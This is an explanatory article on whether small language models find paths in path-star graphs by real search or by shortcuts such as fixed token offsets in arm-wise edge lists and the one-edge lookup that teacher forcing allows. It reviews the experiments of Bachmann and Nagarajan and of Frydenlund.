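# Path-finding in graphs by language models: search, or shortcuts from the order of the prompt

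## Graphs as prompts, and what counts as search

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and edges that join pairs of them. In a directed graph, every edge has a direction, so 12→6 leads from node 12 to node 6 but not back. A path is a series of edges joined end to end, and path-finding is the task of producing a path from a start node, s, to a goal node, t. Textbook algorithms solve this task exactly, and anyone can check an answer by looking up its edges. Path-finding is therefore a convenient test of whether a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, can plan an answer before it writes the first piece.

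The task is less artificial than it looks because it is equivalent to finding proofs in a very simple logic, as Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. For example, "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded" is an edge, and a path from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver" is a proof that she can shiver.

A model that gives a correct path may have found it by search or by a shortcut. In search, the model computes the path from the edges themselves, so its answer would be correct however the graph was listed or labelled. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data without the computation the task is meant to require. Both can produce the same score on the same test, and most experimental work on this subject aims to distinguish them.

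### How a language model reads a graph

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in these experiments, often single node names, so the graph has to be written as a line of text. The prompt is usually an edge list, which gives the node pairs with a separator between them, plus a query that names s and t. Many papers call this an adjacency list. The list must put the edges in some order, although the graph itself has none. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, objects to this because the model's output then depends on a choice that has no meaning.

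One run through the model's layers, a forward pass, yields a probability for every possible next token. To write a longer answer, the model adds a token to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole answer r₁, …, rₙ to a prompt p is then a product:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so the format of next-token prediction doesn't rule out planning. But training may not find the right function. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish between how a model generates an answer and how it is trained, which people often confuse. When the model answers a question, it predicts each token from the question and the tokens it has already generated. During training, it usually receives the *correct* earlier tokens, even if it would have written different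 ones, and learns to raise the probability of the correct next token. This is called teacher forcing. If the right path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2, then the training step for 59 supplies 29, 12 and 6 as input.

Attention is the operation by which a layer moves information between tokens. In most language models it is causal, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This rarely causes problems for ordinary prose, but it does for a shuffled edge list. Suppose 6→59 appears before 12→6. The tokens of 6→59 can't draw on those of 12→6, so the model has to connect the two edges at 12→6. If the order were reversed, it would have to connect them at 6→59, in the other direction. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, notes that the model must therefore learn two separate routing rules for adjoining edges. The position of the query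 matters for the same reason. If it comes after the graph, the model processes every edge before the goal is stated.

The model can use information from the whole prompt when it processes the final token, but it has a fixed number of layers. If a calculation takes many consecutive steps, the model must either fit them into those layers or continue the calculation in its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer.

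### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star graph, which reduces path-finding to one decision. In the notation of *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), the graph has D arms that share only the start node s. Each arm has M nodes, including s, so the graph has D(M − 1) + 1 nodes. The goal t is the last node of one arm, and the model must write out that arm from s to t.

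Frydenlund's 2025 paper illustrates the task with a graph of twelve arms, in which the correct one is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Three arms are enough to see how it works. Keep that one and add 29, 41, 17, 8, 33 and 29, 5, 70, 24, 11. Now s = 29, t = 2, D = 3 and M = 5, and a shuffled edge list might read:

6→59, 29→41, 17→8, 12→6, 70→24, 29→12, 8→33, 59→2, 29→5, 41→17, 24→11, 5→70

The only choice is at the first step, from 29 to 12, 41 or 5, because after that each node has a single outgoing edge. Each of the three neighbours of 29 has one edge in and one edge out, and each begins an arm of the same length, so a model that ignores t can only guess among them. Since the generator chose the goal arm at random, the guess is right with probability 1/D, which is 1/3 here and 1/12 in Frydenlund's graph. If the model then follows the edges without error, it gets the whole path right with the same probability.

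This baseline changes with D, so raw accuracies are hard to compare across values of D. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) rescales accuracy to a skill score, (accuracy − 1/D) / (1 − 1/D), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill score of 0.4 with two arms and about 0.67 with ten.

A person with a pencil can easily solve the puzzle by working backward from the goal, 2. The only edge that ends in 2 is 59→2. The edge that ends in 59 is 6→59, the edge that ends in 6 is 12→6, and the edge that ends in 12 is 29→12, which begins at the start node, s. Reading the nodes in reverse gives the path 29→12→6→59→2. Each step has only one option because every node except s has exactly one incoming edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan chose such an easy task so that nobody could blame a model's failure on the difficulty of the problem, which is why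 the failure is interesting.

### Ways to search

Breadth-first search spreads out from s one level per round. In the example, it reaches 12, 41 and 5 in the first round, 6, 17 and 70 in the second, 59, 8 and 24 in the third, and 2, 33 and 11 in the fourth, when it finds the goal. It needs few rounds but has to keep track of every arm at once.

Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. If it takes the neighbours of 29 in listed order, it starts with 41, reaches a dead end at 33, returns to 29, and then goes through 12 to reach 2. It stores only one branch at a time, but it can explore every wrong branch first if the neighbours are listed in an unlucky order.

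The person with the pencil used backward search. Xu and colleagues compare breadth-first, depth-first and backward search on star graphs with k arms of m nodes each, not counting s. Breadth-first search takes m consecutive steps with k branches in parallel, depth-first search takes up to about k·m steps, and backward search takes m steps with a single branch. Backward search takes the least work here because each node on an arm has only one incoming edge. Where nodes have several, searching backward also requires choices. Two-armed stars are also a special case, because following one arm is enough to tell which of the two ends in t.

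All three methods count as search. An experiment that finds no sign of one of them has not thereby excluded the others.

### Lookahead

Some path-finding problems call for hardly any search, even when the path is long. Lookahead is the number of edges that a solver must explore before it can know the correct next node. Saparov and colleagues, who work with directed graphs without cycles, define it as

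L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where |P| is the number of edges on the path from s to t and the Sᵢ are the paths that leave s and share nothing else with P. In words: the search can stop when it reaches the goal, or when it has exhausted every alternative.

In a graph with the edges s→a, a→b, b→t and s→x, the path from s to t has three edges, but the lookahead is 1. The node x is not the goal and leads nowhere, and since the problem guarantees that a path exists, the next node must be a. Adding x→y and y→z leaves the correct path unchanged but raises the lookahead to 3, because the search can't distinguish a from x until it reaches t or exhausts the branch through x. A benchmark of long paths with short dead ends would therefore test very little search. Low lookahead is normal in randomly generated graphs. Saparov and colleagues found that their simplest generator produced mostly problems with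 a lookahead of 1 or 2.

Papers count the length of a path differently. The arm 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 has a lookahead of 4 by Saparov's formula and a depth of 4 for Xu and colleagues, who count the nodes after s. Frydenlund gives it M = 5, and the path length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments is also 5, since both include s. Even equal counts can mean different things. On an arm with only two nodes after s, Saparov's formula gives 2, while Xu and colleagues hold that the problem needs no lookahead, because the answer is the node joined to t and a single match finds it. They leave such graphs out of their analysis. A claim that a model "looks three steps ahead" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the paper whose count it uses.

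Bachmann and Nagarajan also use "lookahead" more broadly, to describe any task in which the model must work out a later token before an earlier one. Finding a path in a path-star graph is one such task, because the model must establish where an arm ends before it can write the start of the arm.

### A working criterion

If a model searches, the order of the edge list and the names of the nodes should not decide whether it is right. Write E for the edge list, σ for a reordering of it and π for a renaming of the nodes. A searching model f should satisfy:

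f(σ(π(E)), π(s), π(t)) is a valid path from π(s) to π(t), for every σ and every π.

The condition is necessary because the set of edges alone determines which paths exist. Reordering the edges does not change that set, and renaming the nodes changes the labels in the question and the answer together. A procedure that correctly computes a path from the edges will therefore still do so after either change. If a procedure becomes wrong after one of these changes, it was using something other than the edges or was not carrying out the computation reliably.

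Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, observe that the order of an edge list can change how much work a solver must do. If all edges from a node are listed together, the solver can read off its neighbours in one place. If the list is shuffled, it must scan the whole list for each lookup or regroup the edges first. A model with limited layers may run a genuine search on the grouped list and fail on the shuffled one, much as a person might. A fall in accuracy after reordering therefore shows that the model does not search reliably, but it does not by itself prove that the model used a shortcut.

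Renaming the nodes is the cleaner test because it doesn't change the amount of work, provided the old names contained no clues. In one task of the Erdős benchmark, a large collection of graph questions, they did. The task asks for a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of edges between two groups of nodes in which no two edges share a node. In the correct solutions, one group always consisted of the numbers from 1 up to some point, and the other consisted of the rest. Herbst and colleagues renamed the nodes, which broke this pattern, and models that had trained on the benchmark became less accurate. This drop is hard to attribute to extra work.

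A model can pass this test without searching, however. If the correct neighbour of s always has more outgoing edges than the others in the training graphs, the model can learn to pick the neighbour with the most outgoing edges. That rule gives the right first step whatever the order of the edges or the names of the nodes, and it never involves looking for t. Only a graph with a different structure would reveal the shortcut. Saparov and colleagues added extra nodes and edges to their training graphs to make the number of edges at a node less of a clue.

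A model can also be invariant because of its architecture, whether or not it is competent at the task. Vajda modified a pretrained language model so that its output provably does not depend on the order in which the prompt lists the nodes. On the GraphQA benchmark, the modified model answers about 90 per cent of shortest-path questions correctly, but only about 31 per cent of triangle-counting questions. A model that guesses among the D arms of a path-star graph also has a stable score, 1/D. To meet the criterion, a model's answers must stay *correct* when the order changes, on graphs varied enough that a rule of thumb would fail.

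A model can be searching and still give different answers when the edges are reordered. Consider the edges s→a, s→b, a→t and b→t. A depth-first search that takes children in listed order returns s, a, t. If the first two edges are swapped, the same algorithm returns s, b, t, which is also valid. Path-star graphs have only one correct path, but most graphs have more, and a graph can have many valid searches. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) describes a random weighted graph with more valid depth-first traversals than shortest-path solutions. A benchmark that compares each answer with one stored path would mark some valid answers as errors. Saparov and colleagues instead accept a next node if it lies on any path to the goal.

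Large pretrained models show a similar dependence outside graphs. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave open-weight models puzzles in which five entities each take a different value and several assignments satisfy all the constraints. The models tended to return one particular solution, often the one that a depth-first search would reach first if it began with the most constrained entity and tried values in their stated order. Reversing the order of the values, both where the prompt declared them and where it listed the exclusions, raised the share of answers matching the solution predicted for the new order by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models. Yet randomising the presentation or the search order lowered validity by at most 3 percentage points on these puzzles. Hou and Tang claim only that the outputs behave as if such a search had taken place, which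 is appropriate because another mechanism could produce the same pattern. Still, a change of answer that leaves validity intact is not evidence of a shortcut.

Shortcuts in path-finding have three main sources. The order of the edges can reveal the path, for instance when the edges of each arm are listed together and the first step appears at a fixed distance before t. Teacher forcing reveals the earlier part of the answer, so a model can fit most of a path by looking up the one edge that leaves the node just revealed. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. The shape of the training graphs can make a crude rule about edge counts or short dead ends correct often enough that training does not move the model beyond it.

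## How the order of the edges can give the path away

Experimenters usually shuffle an edge list before they give it to a model. How they shuffle it affects both whether a small model learns the path-star task and what its success would mean. Frydenlund's two papers on the task use three shuffles, which preserve different amounts of each arm's structure.

### Three shuffles of one graph

The earlier graph has the arms 29, 12, 6, 59, 2; 29, 41, 17, 8, 33; and 29, 5, 70, 24, 11, where s is 29 and t is 2. Frydenlund writes each edge as three tokens, "u v |", where u is the node nearer to s, v is the node farther away, and | marks the end of the edge.

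An edge-wise shuffle puts all twelve edges in random order:

6 59 | 29 41 | 17 8 | 12 6 | 70 24 | 29 12 | 8 33 | 59 2 | 29 5 | 41 17 | 24 11 | 5 70 |

An arm-wise shuffle keeps each arm in one piece, with its edges in path order, and changes only the order of the arms:

29 41 | 41 17 | 17 8 | 8 33 | 29 12 | 12 6 | 6 59 | 59 2 | 29 5 | 5 70 | 70 24 | 24 11 |

A causal-wise shuffle mixes the edges of different arms but keeps path order within each arm:

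29 5 | 29 12 | 12 6 | 29 41 | 5 70 | 6 59 | 41 17 | 70 24 | 59 2 | 17 8 | 24 11 | 8 33 |

To build a causal-wise list, Frydenlund picks an arm at random, takes its remaining edge nearest to s, and repeats until no edges are left. This guarantees only the order within each arm. The caption to Frydenlund's example describes a stricter order, in which no edge comes before one nearer to s, but the example breaks that rule. The example here breaks it too, because 12→6 comes before 29→41, which is nearer to s.

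For this graph, the edge-wise shuffle chooses among 479,001,600 possible orders, the causal-wise shuffle among 34,650, and the arm-wise shuffle among 6.

### A fixed distance from the goal to the first step

In an arm-wise list, the goal arm is an unbroken run of M − 1 edges. Number the tokens of this run from 0. Token 0 is s and token 1 is the first step. The goal is the second node of the last edge, and M − 2 edges of three tokens each come before that edge, so the goal is token 3(M − 2) + 1. The distance from the goal back to the first step is therefore

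[3(M − 2) + 1] − 1 = 3(M − 2),

which is 9 when M = 5. In the arm-wise list above, counting back nine tokens from 2 leads to 12, the correct answer. The same count works wherever the arm stands in the list and whatever labels its nodes have. A model that has learned it can solve the task without connecting any two edges.

Frydenlund gives other numbers for this shortcut. The 2025 paper describes it as looking back "M-1 positions" from t. This is correct as a count of edges that includes the goal's own edge, since the first step is in the fourth edge from the end of the arm. It can't be a count of tokens, because four tokens back from 2 is the node 6. The program in Frydenlund's 2024 paper uses an offset of 3(M − 3) + 1, or 7 tokens, because it stops at the other mention of the first step, at the beginning of 12→6. All three describe the same rule, but anyone who looks for it inside a trained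 model needs the distance in tokens.

A transformer can carry out the rule in two attention operations. Each token in the graph copies the token nine places before it. To write the first step, the model finds the token in the graph that matches t and reads off what that token has copied. The amount of work doesn't grow with the length of the arms. Frydenlund's 2024 program makes this precise in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. Arm-wise lists need a constant number of layers. For edge-wise lists, the simpler programs need a number of layers proportional to M, and a more complicated one needs a number proportional to log M.

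Bachmann and Nagarajan describe an attention head that both solutions would use, which finds a node in the list and outputs the token k places before it. In their edge format, a model can trace an arm backward by applying such a head with k = 2 once for each edge. If the edges are listed arm by arm, a single application with a larger k can replace the whole trace.

The rule fails when the order changes. In the edge-wise list, the token nine places before the goal is 24, which belongs to another arm. In the causal-wise list, it is 59, which is on the right arm but is not the first step.

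Varying the length of the arms would not remove the problem from arm-wise lists. Each arm's run begins with s, so the first step is always the token after the last mention of s before t, and this version of the shortcut works without a fixed M. In the example, 12 follows the last 29 before 2, so 12 is the first step.

Frydenlund introduced the arm-wise shuffle in 2024 to test whether breaking up the arms made the path-star task hard. Frydenlund trained small six-layer decoder-only models, which use causal attention, from scratch on two million examples with M = 5. There were eleven runs with different random seeds for each D from 2 to 5, and a run counted as successful if it got at least 95 per cent of whole paths right. With the query in front of the graph, all 44 runs on arm-wise lists succeeded and all 44 on edge-wise lists failed.

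Frydenlund did not examine how the successful models found their answers, so the models may or may not have used the fixed distance. But a perfect score on arm-wise lists is not evidence of search, because a rule that never follows an edge would also produce one.

### One routing rule or two

The causal-wise shuffle removes the fixed distance. In the example above, the first step is 21 tokens before the goal, but in other causal-wise lists of the same graph the distance can be any multiple of three from 9 to 33. This order still makes the task easier because of causal attention.

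Suppose the model labels each edge with the first step of its arm. It can label 29→12 with 12 immediately, because that edge leaves s. In a causal-wise list, 12→6 comes later, so the model can look back from there to the edge that ends in 12 and copy its label. It can apply the same rule at 6→59 and 59→2, each time copying the label of the edge that ends where the current one begins. The edge that contains the goal, 59→2, then has the label 12, which the model can read off.

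In the edge-wise list, the edges of the goal arm appear in the order 6→59, 12→6, 29→12, 59→2. When the model reaches 12→6, no earlier edge ends in 12, because 29→12 comes later. The label can't pass from a later edge to an earlier one, so the single rule fails at the first join.

Frydenlund's 2024 paper gives a RASP program that overcomes this. It keeps two pieces of information at its current edge: the first step of the arm, and the farthest node to which it has traced the arm. It then needs two rules:

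- If the next edge of the path is earlier in the list, stay at the current edge and update the farthest node.
- If the next edge is later in the list, copy the first step forward to it and continue from there.

On the edge-wise list, the program starts at 29→12, with 12 as both the first step and the farthest node. The edges 12→6 and 6→59 come earlier in the list, so the farthest node becomes 6 and then 59. The edge 59→2 comes later, so the program copies the first step, 12, to that edge, next to the goal.

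This proves that a decoder-only transformer with enough layers can represent a solution for edge-wise lists, but not that training will find it. The model would have to learn both rules and apply them in a sequence that changes from arm to arm. An arm with four edges can appear in 24 orders, only one of which is path order. If the list is always in path order, the model only needs to copy forward.

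### Results for edge-wise and causal-wise lists

Frydenlund (2025) tested whether this difference matters in practice. The models were again decoder-only transformers trained from scratch, but with eight layers, two attention heads and 64-dimensional embeddings. Each model trained on 100 million freshly generated examples that all had the same D and M, with the query before the graph. Across the study, D ranged from 2 to 5 and M from 5 to 15, but Frydenlund stopped moving to larger graphs once runs began to fail. Each combination of D and M had five seeds.

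A run counted as successful if it got the whole path right more than 95 per cent of the time. Frydenlund also recorded whether each run beat the guessing rate, 1/D, by more than ten percentage points.

On edge-wise lists, none of the 40 runs passed either threshold. These runs covered D from 2 to 5 with M = 5 and M = 7, so the smallest graphs had only nine nodes. In 39 runs, the model's accuracy on the first step was exactly that of guessing, and in the other run it did not learn to write the rest of the arm either.

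The causal-wise results were very different. The table gives the number of successful runs out of five and, in brackets, the number that beat guessing by more than ten points.

| | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 5 | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 3 (5) |
| M = 7 | 5 (5) | 3 (4) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| M = 9 | 2 (5) | 0 (2) | not run | not run |
| M = 12 | 0 (4) | 0 (1) | not run | not run |

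At M = 5, putting the edges of each arm in path order raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 20. The graphs, the model and the training objective stayed the same, so the order of the edges accounts for part of the difficulty.

Frydenlund chose the training settings using causal-wise lists, which may favour those lists in the comparison. But settings can't be tuned on a task that no run learns, and Frydenlund repeated the edge-wise runs with the settings that had worked. Badly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to have caused the edge-wise failure, though other settings might still suit edge-wise lists better.

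Path order doesn't solve the whole problem. Success falls as the arms get longer, and some of that decline may come from the number of layers. Frydenlund chose eight layers so that a model could follow an arm one edge at a time when M is less than eight. Longer arms require the more complicated logarithmic method. But even with arm length fixed at M = 7, the number of successful runs falls from five with two arms to none with four.

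Frydenlund's earlier experiments tested the causal-attention argument more directly, using an encoder-decoder model. This model reads the prompt with attention in both directions, so its representation of each edge can use information from every other edge, and then writes its answer from left to right. If causal attention were the only obstacle, the model should handle edge-wise lists easily, but it failed in all 44 runs. When Frydenlund added training examples that paired each graph with a second goal, the encoder-decoder model succeeded in 4 of 44 runs, while the decoder-only model still succeeded in none. Removing the causal restriction on the prompt therefore helped a little, but something else was also preventing the models from learning.

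Another 2025 result fits this reading. Frydenlund combined causal-wise lists with masking, a change to training that hides some of the answer tokens. Three of five runs then learned graphs with D = 5 and M = 9. With masking alone on edge-wise lists, no run succeeded at that size, and path order alone had failed with three arms of that length. Frydenlund concludes that the two changes address different problems.

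The models that succeeded on causal-wise lists may have searched for the path, so their success cannot be interpreted in the same way as success on arm-wise lists. Passing the label from edge to edge is a forward search that follows all the arms in parallel. A model that had learned only this rule would fail on an edge-wise list because it would also need the other rule there, so its failure would not show that it had used a shortcut. Frydenlund did not look inside the models to establish which method they had learned.

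Path order still leaves a weaker positional clue. With two arms, the one that starts first in the list also tends to end first. A model could check whether t is in the last edge of the list and choose the arm that starts later if it is, or the other arm if it isn't. If the shuffle picks each unfinished arm with equal probability, this rule is right in 21 out of 32 cases when M = 5, or about 66 per cent. A model could therefore exceed Frydenlund's lower threshold of 60 per cent without following any edges. At M = 12, the rule is right only about 59 per cent of the time.

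This affects how to read the bracketed numbers. Frydenlund assumes that a run passing only the lower threshold would have learned the task with more training, but some of these runs may instead have picked up a positional clue. The clue can't explain the successes above 95 per cent.

### The query before or after the graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan put the query after the graph. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund compared this placement with putting the query first. On arm-wise lists, all 44 runs succeeded with the query first, but only 17 of 44 succeeded with the query last. Those 17 were all eleven runs with two arms, four of the eleven with three arms, and one of the eleven each with four and five arms.

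The fixed distance from t to the first step depends only on the list, so it is the same in both layouts. The models with the query last could therefore have used a perfect shortcut, but they usually failed to learn it. Whether a model learns even a simple shortcut may depend on how the prompt is laid out.

Frydenlund's explanation is that the position of the query determines what information the model has while it processes the edges. If the query comes first, it has already identified s, so the model can recognise the edges that leave s. When the query comes last, the model can identify s only by its D edges, but causal attention prevents it from counting edges that come later in the list.

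On edge-wise lists, the placement made no difference to the number of successes, which was zero either way.

### Fixed positions and fixed sizes

The layout of the answer also contains clues. Every answer begins with s and, if all arms have the same length, ends with t in position M. Both nodes are in the query, so the model can copy them into place without using the graph. In Frydenlund's 2024 training curves, s is the first token to reach 100 per cent accuracy and t is the second, although t comes last in the answer.

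This can make a failed model look competent if accuracy is averaged over tokens. With D = 3 and M = 5, a model can copy s and t, look up the two nodes between the first step and t, and guess the first step. When given the correct earlier tokens, it would get (4 + 1/3)/5 of the tokens right, or about 87 per cent. It would still get only a third of whole paths right, so accuracy on the first step is much more informative.

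Bachmann and Nagarajan had a good reason to keep D and M fixed. Their test graphs had the same shape as their training graphs, so unfamiliar path lengths could not explain the failure. But fixing D and M also makes the position of t predictable and removes shorter arms from which the model might have learned.

In 2025, Frydenlund instead mixed arm lengths from M = 2 to M = 5, and all 20 runs on edge-wise lists succeeded on the same mixture. No runs succeeded when the number of arms was mixed and M stayed at 5. Mixing lengths prevents the model from relying on a fixed position for t, but Frydenlund attributes the improvement mainly to the shorter arms, which train the model on parts of the longer problem.

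### Fixed datasets

A model can also fail because it memorises its training examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 fixed examples, with node labels drawn from 100 possible labels. The models fitted the training data perfectly but chose the first step on new graphs no better than chance. According to Frydenlund, Bachmann and Nagarajan shuffled the edges only once, before training, so each graph always appeared in the same order. Frydenlund's 2024 experiments reshuffled the edges on every pass through the data, but the graphs and goals still repeated.

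The number of possible combinations of graph and goal shows why repetition is a problem. For |V| available labels, Frydenlund counts

Z = D × |V|! / (|V| − D(M − 1) − 1)!

With D = 3, M = 5 and 100 labels, Z is about 1.3 × 10²⁶, so a dataset of a few million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. The model can then fit the training set by associating some accidental combination of nodes with the correct first step and ignoring the goal t, but this association is useless on a new graph.

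Frydenlund first dealt with this by adding what the 2024 paper calls structured samples, which are copies of a training graph with a different goal and therefore a different correct arm. An association that ignores the goal t gives the wrong answer for at least one of the copies. On arm-wise lists with the query last and four arms, adding one structured sample per graph raised the number of successful runs from one in eleven to ten in eleven. Those models had failed because they overfitted, even though the list contained an easy route to the answer.

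On edge-wise lists, one structured sample per graph stopped the six-layer decoder-only model from overfitting in every run with three or more arms, but none of these runs succeeded. Memorisation was therefore a problem, but not the main one. The benefit was also unreliable. With two structured samples per graph, all the three-arm runs overfitted again, and a larger model with one sample overfitted in every run with three or four arms.

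In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund generated new examples throughout training, so there was no fixed dataset to memorise, and used only as many labels as the graph had nodes. For three arms with M = 5, that means 13 labels instead of 100, which reduces Z to about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. With the query first, the edge-wise baseline still failed in all 40 runs.

These choices can still decide the outcome when another part of the training changes. In another 2025 experiment, Frydenlund let any node after s on the correct arm be the goal during training but tested only with the last node. Of 20 runs, 16 learned edge-wise graphs with M = 5 when the examples were fresh, the set of labels was small and the query came first. Only 3 of 20 did with a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the query last, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's layout.

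Frydenlund changed all three conditions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the experiment does show that a single run in the original layout could easily make a workable training method look like a failure.

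## How training with revealed answers teaches a one-edge lookup

Frydenlund's baseline models guessed the first step even on fully shuffled edge lists and with new examples throughout training, so positional clues and memorised datasets can't be the whole explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed another cause in the 2024 paper that started the debate about this task. They argued that teacher forcing reveals so much of the answer that a model can learn nearly all of it without looking for the goal.

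### What the model learns from each token

In the running example, teacher forcing splits the answer into five separate predictions.

| Token to predict | Answer so far | Simplest rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | none | copy s from the query |
| 12 | 29 | trace the arm back from 2 |
| 6 | 29, 12 | find the edge that leaves 12 |
| 59 | 29, 12, 6 | find the edge that leaves 6 |
| 2 | 29, 12, 6, 59 | find the edge that leaves 59, or copy t |

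The lookup that gives 6, 59 and 2 never uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan named it the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its coach. The horse's answers were wrong when the coach was absent. In teacher forcing, the revealed tokens play the same role as the coach's cues.

Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily. An induction head, a type of attention head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Because 12 appears twice in the edge list, in 29→12 and in 12→6, the head must also select the occurrence that begins an edge. Predicting 12 itself takes three lookups in a row, backward from 2.

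Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the model to learn the simple rule first. Once it predicts 6, 59 and 2 with near certainty, those tokens add almost nothing to the training loss, so they no longer change the model much. The only large term left is −log P(12 | p, 29), where p is the prompt. Even with an arm of 20 nodes, the model would have just one token from which to learn which arm to choose.

At test time, the model has to produce the 12 itself. It writes 29, guesses among 12, 41 and 5, and then follows the arm it picked. More training data wouldn't correct this, because the one-edge lookup gives the right answer on every training example.

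### Why the first step is hard to learn alone

The model could have learned how to find the first step from the later tokens. The first backward lookup gives 59, the second gives 6, and the third gives 12. But once the model predicts 59 and 6 by the forward rule, it has to discover the whole backward procedure from the final result, 12.

Suppose the model can choose among ten operations at each step, and only one of them finds the preceding node. Only one of the 10³, or 1,000, ways to fill the three steps is then right. A single wrong operation sends the trace to an unrelated node, so a procedure with two correct steps does no better than one with none, and training can't improve the procedure one step at a time. With 20 nodes on the arm, there are 18 lookups and 10¹⁸ combinations.

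Bachmann and Nagarajan's proposition states that learning from the first token alone takes time at least on the order of |C|ˡ, where |C| is the number of candidate operations and l is the number of steps. It rests on strong assumptions, and they list several exceptions. The most important is that the path-star task repeats the same operation, so a learner that tended to use one operation throughout would have only ten procedures to try, however long the arm. Pretraining on worked path-finding examples could also make the right procedure easy to find.

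On a very small graph, a model could instead memorise where the first step appears in the list for each possible order of the edges, whatever the labels are. The smallest graph in the 2024 experiments has eight edges, which can be listed in 40,320 orders, and the training set had 200,000 examples. This solution was therefore available in principle, but the models still guessed.

The search argument makes the failure plausible without proving that training must fail. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves describe their case as empirical and conceptual.

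### Compounding errors are a different problem

An older criticism of next-token prediction concerns what happens when a model generates text. If the model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each position, given a correct text so far, then it gets all L tokens right with probability of about

(1 − ε)ᴸ

With ε = 0.01 and L = 200, this is 0.13, so about 87 per cent of answers contain an error. In a stronger version of the criticism, one error makes others more likely, because the model is then continuing a kind of text that was not in its training data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares this to a self-driving car that drifts slowly off the road. The paper also cites a proof that standard next-token training can avoid this amplification entirely if the class of models being trained includes the true distribution of the data.

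The formula assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well. On the path-star task, the model has not learned the first step, where its error rate is about 1 − 1/D, though its error rate is close to zero afterwards. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a model would get 95 per cent of five-token paths right, but on graphs with two arms the models got about half right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also measured directly how much errors compound. They trained a small transformer on graphs with arms of different lengths, gave it the correct first step at test time, and let it write the rest. Its accuracy hardly fell, even when the path had 40 nodes.

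The two failures call for different remedies. If a model's small errors accumulate, a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program could help a model that never learned to plan, which is too strong a claim for the path-star graph. A program could solve that puzzle by forcing the model to start with each neighbour of s in turn and keeping the path that ends in t, but the program would be doing the search and the model would only be following edges.

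### The 2024 experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two 12-layer models from scratch. One was GPT-Mini, a transformer, and the other was a Mamba model, which uses a running internal state instead of attention. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text. They trained the first two for up to 500 passes over the data, in case the models began to generalise late. GPT-2 Large usually fitted the training set after about ten passes.

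The table gives the percentage of whole paths that each model got right on new graphs. In standard training, the model learns the path from s to t with teacher forcing. The other two formats change how the model sees the answer.

| Training format | Model | D = 2, M = 5 | D = 2, M = 20 | D = 5, M = 5 | D = 10, M = 5 | D = 20, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
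| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
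| Reversed | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

With standard training, every model scored within two percentage points of the guessing rate on the first four graphs. Pretraining did not help GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which does not use attention, also failed, so attention was not the cause. The graph with 20 arms was a separate problem because all three models struggled to fit even their training data.

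To check for the one-edge lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model a random neighbour of s as the first step. In the running example, they might give it 29, 41 and see whether it continued with 17, 8, 33. On the first four graphs, the models followed the supplied arm to its end in 95.9 to 100 per cent of cases. They wrote that arm's own last node, 33 in the example, so they weren't copying the goal from the query.

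This test shows that the models had learned the lookup and used it regardless of the goal. It doesn't show that they couldn't search. No legal route leads from 41 to 2, so a model that could search might also continue along the arm. The evidence against search is that accuracy on the first step stayed at about 1/D. For the graph with 20 arms, GPT-2 Large scored zero on the wrong-node test but got 3.5 per cent of whole paths right, which would be unlikely if it couldn't follow arms.

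**The first step without the rest.** The first step is hard to learn even without the lookup. To test whether the lookup was preventing the model from learning it, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. Its accuracy was 50.2, 50.4, 18.9, 10.4 and 4.5 per cent on the five graphs, which is again about chance.

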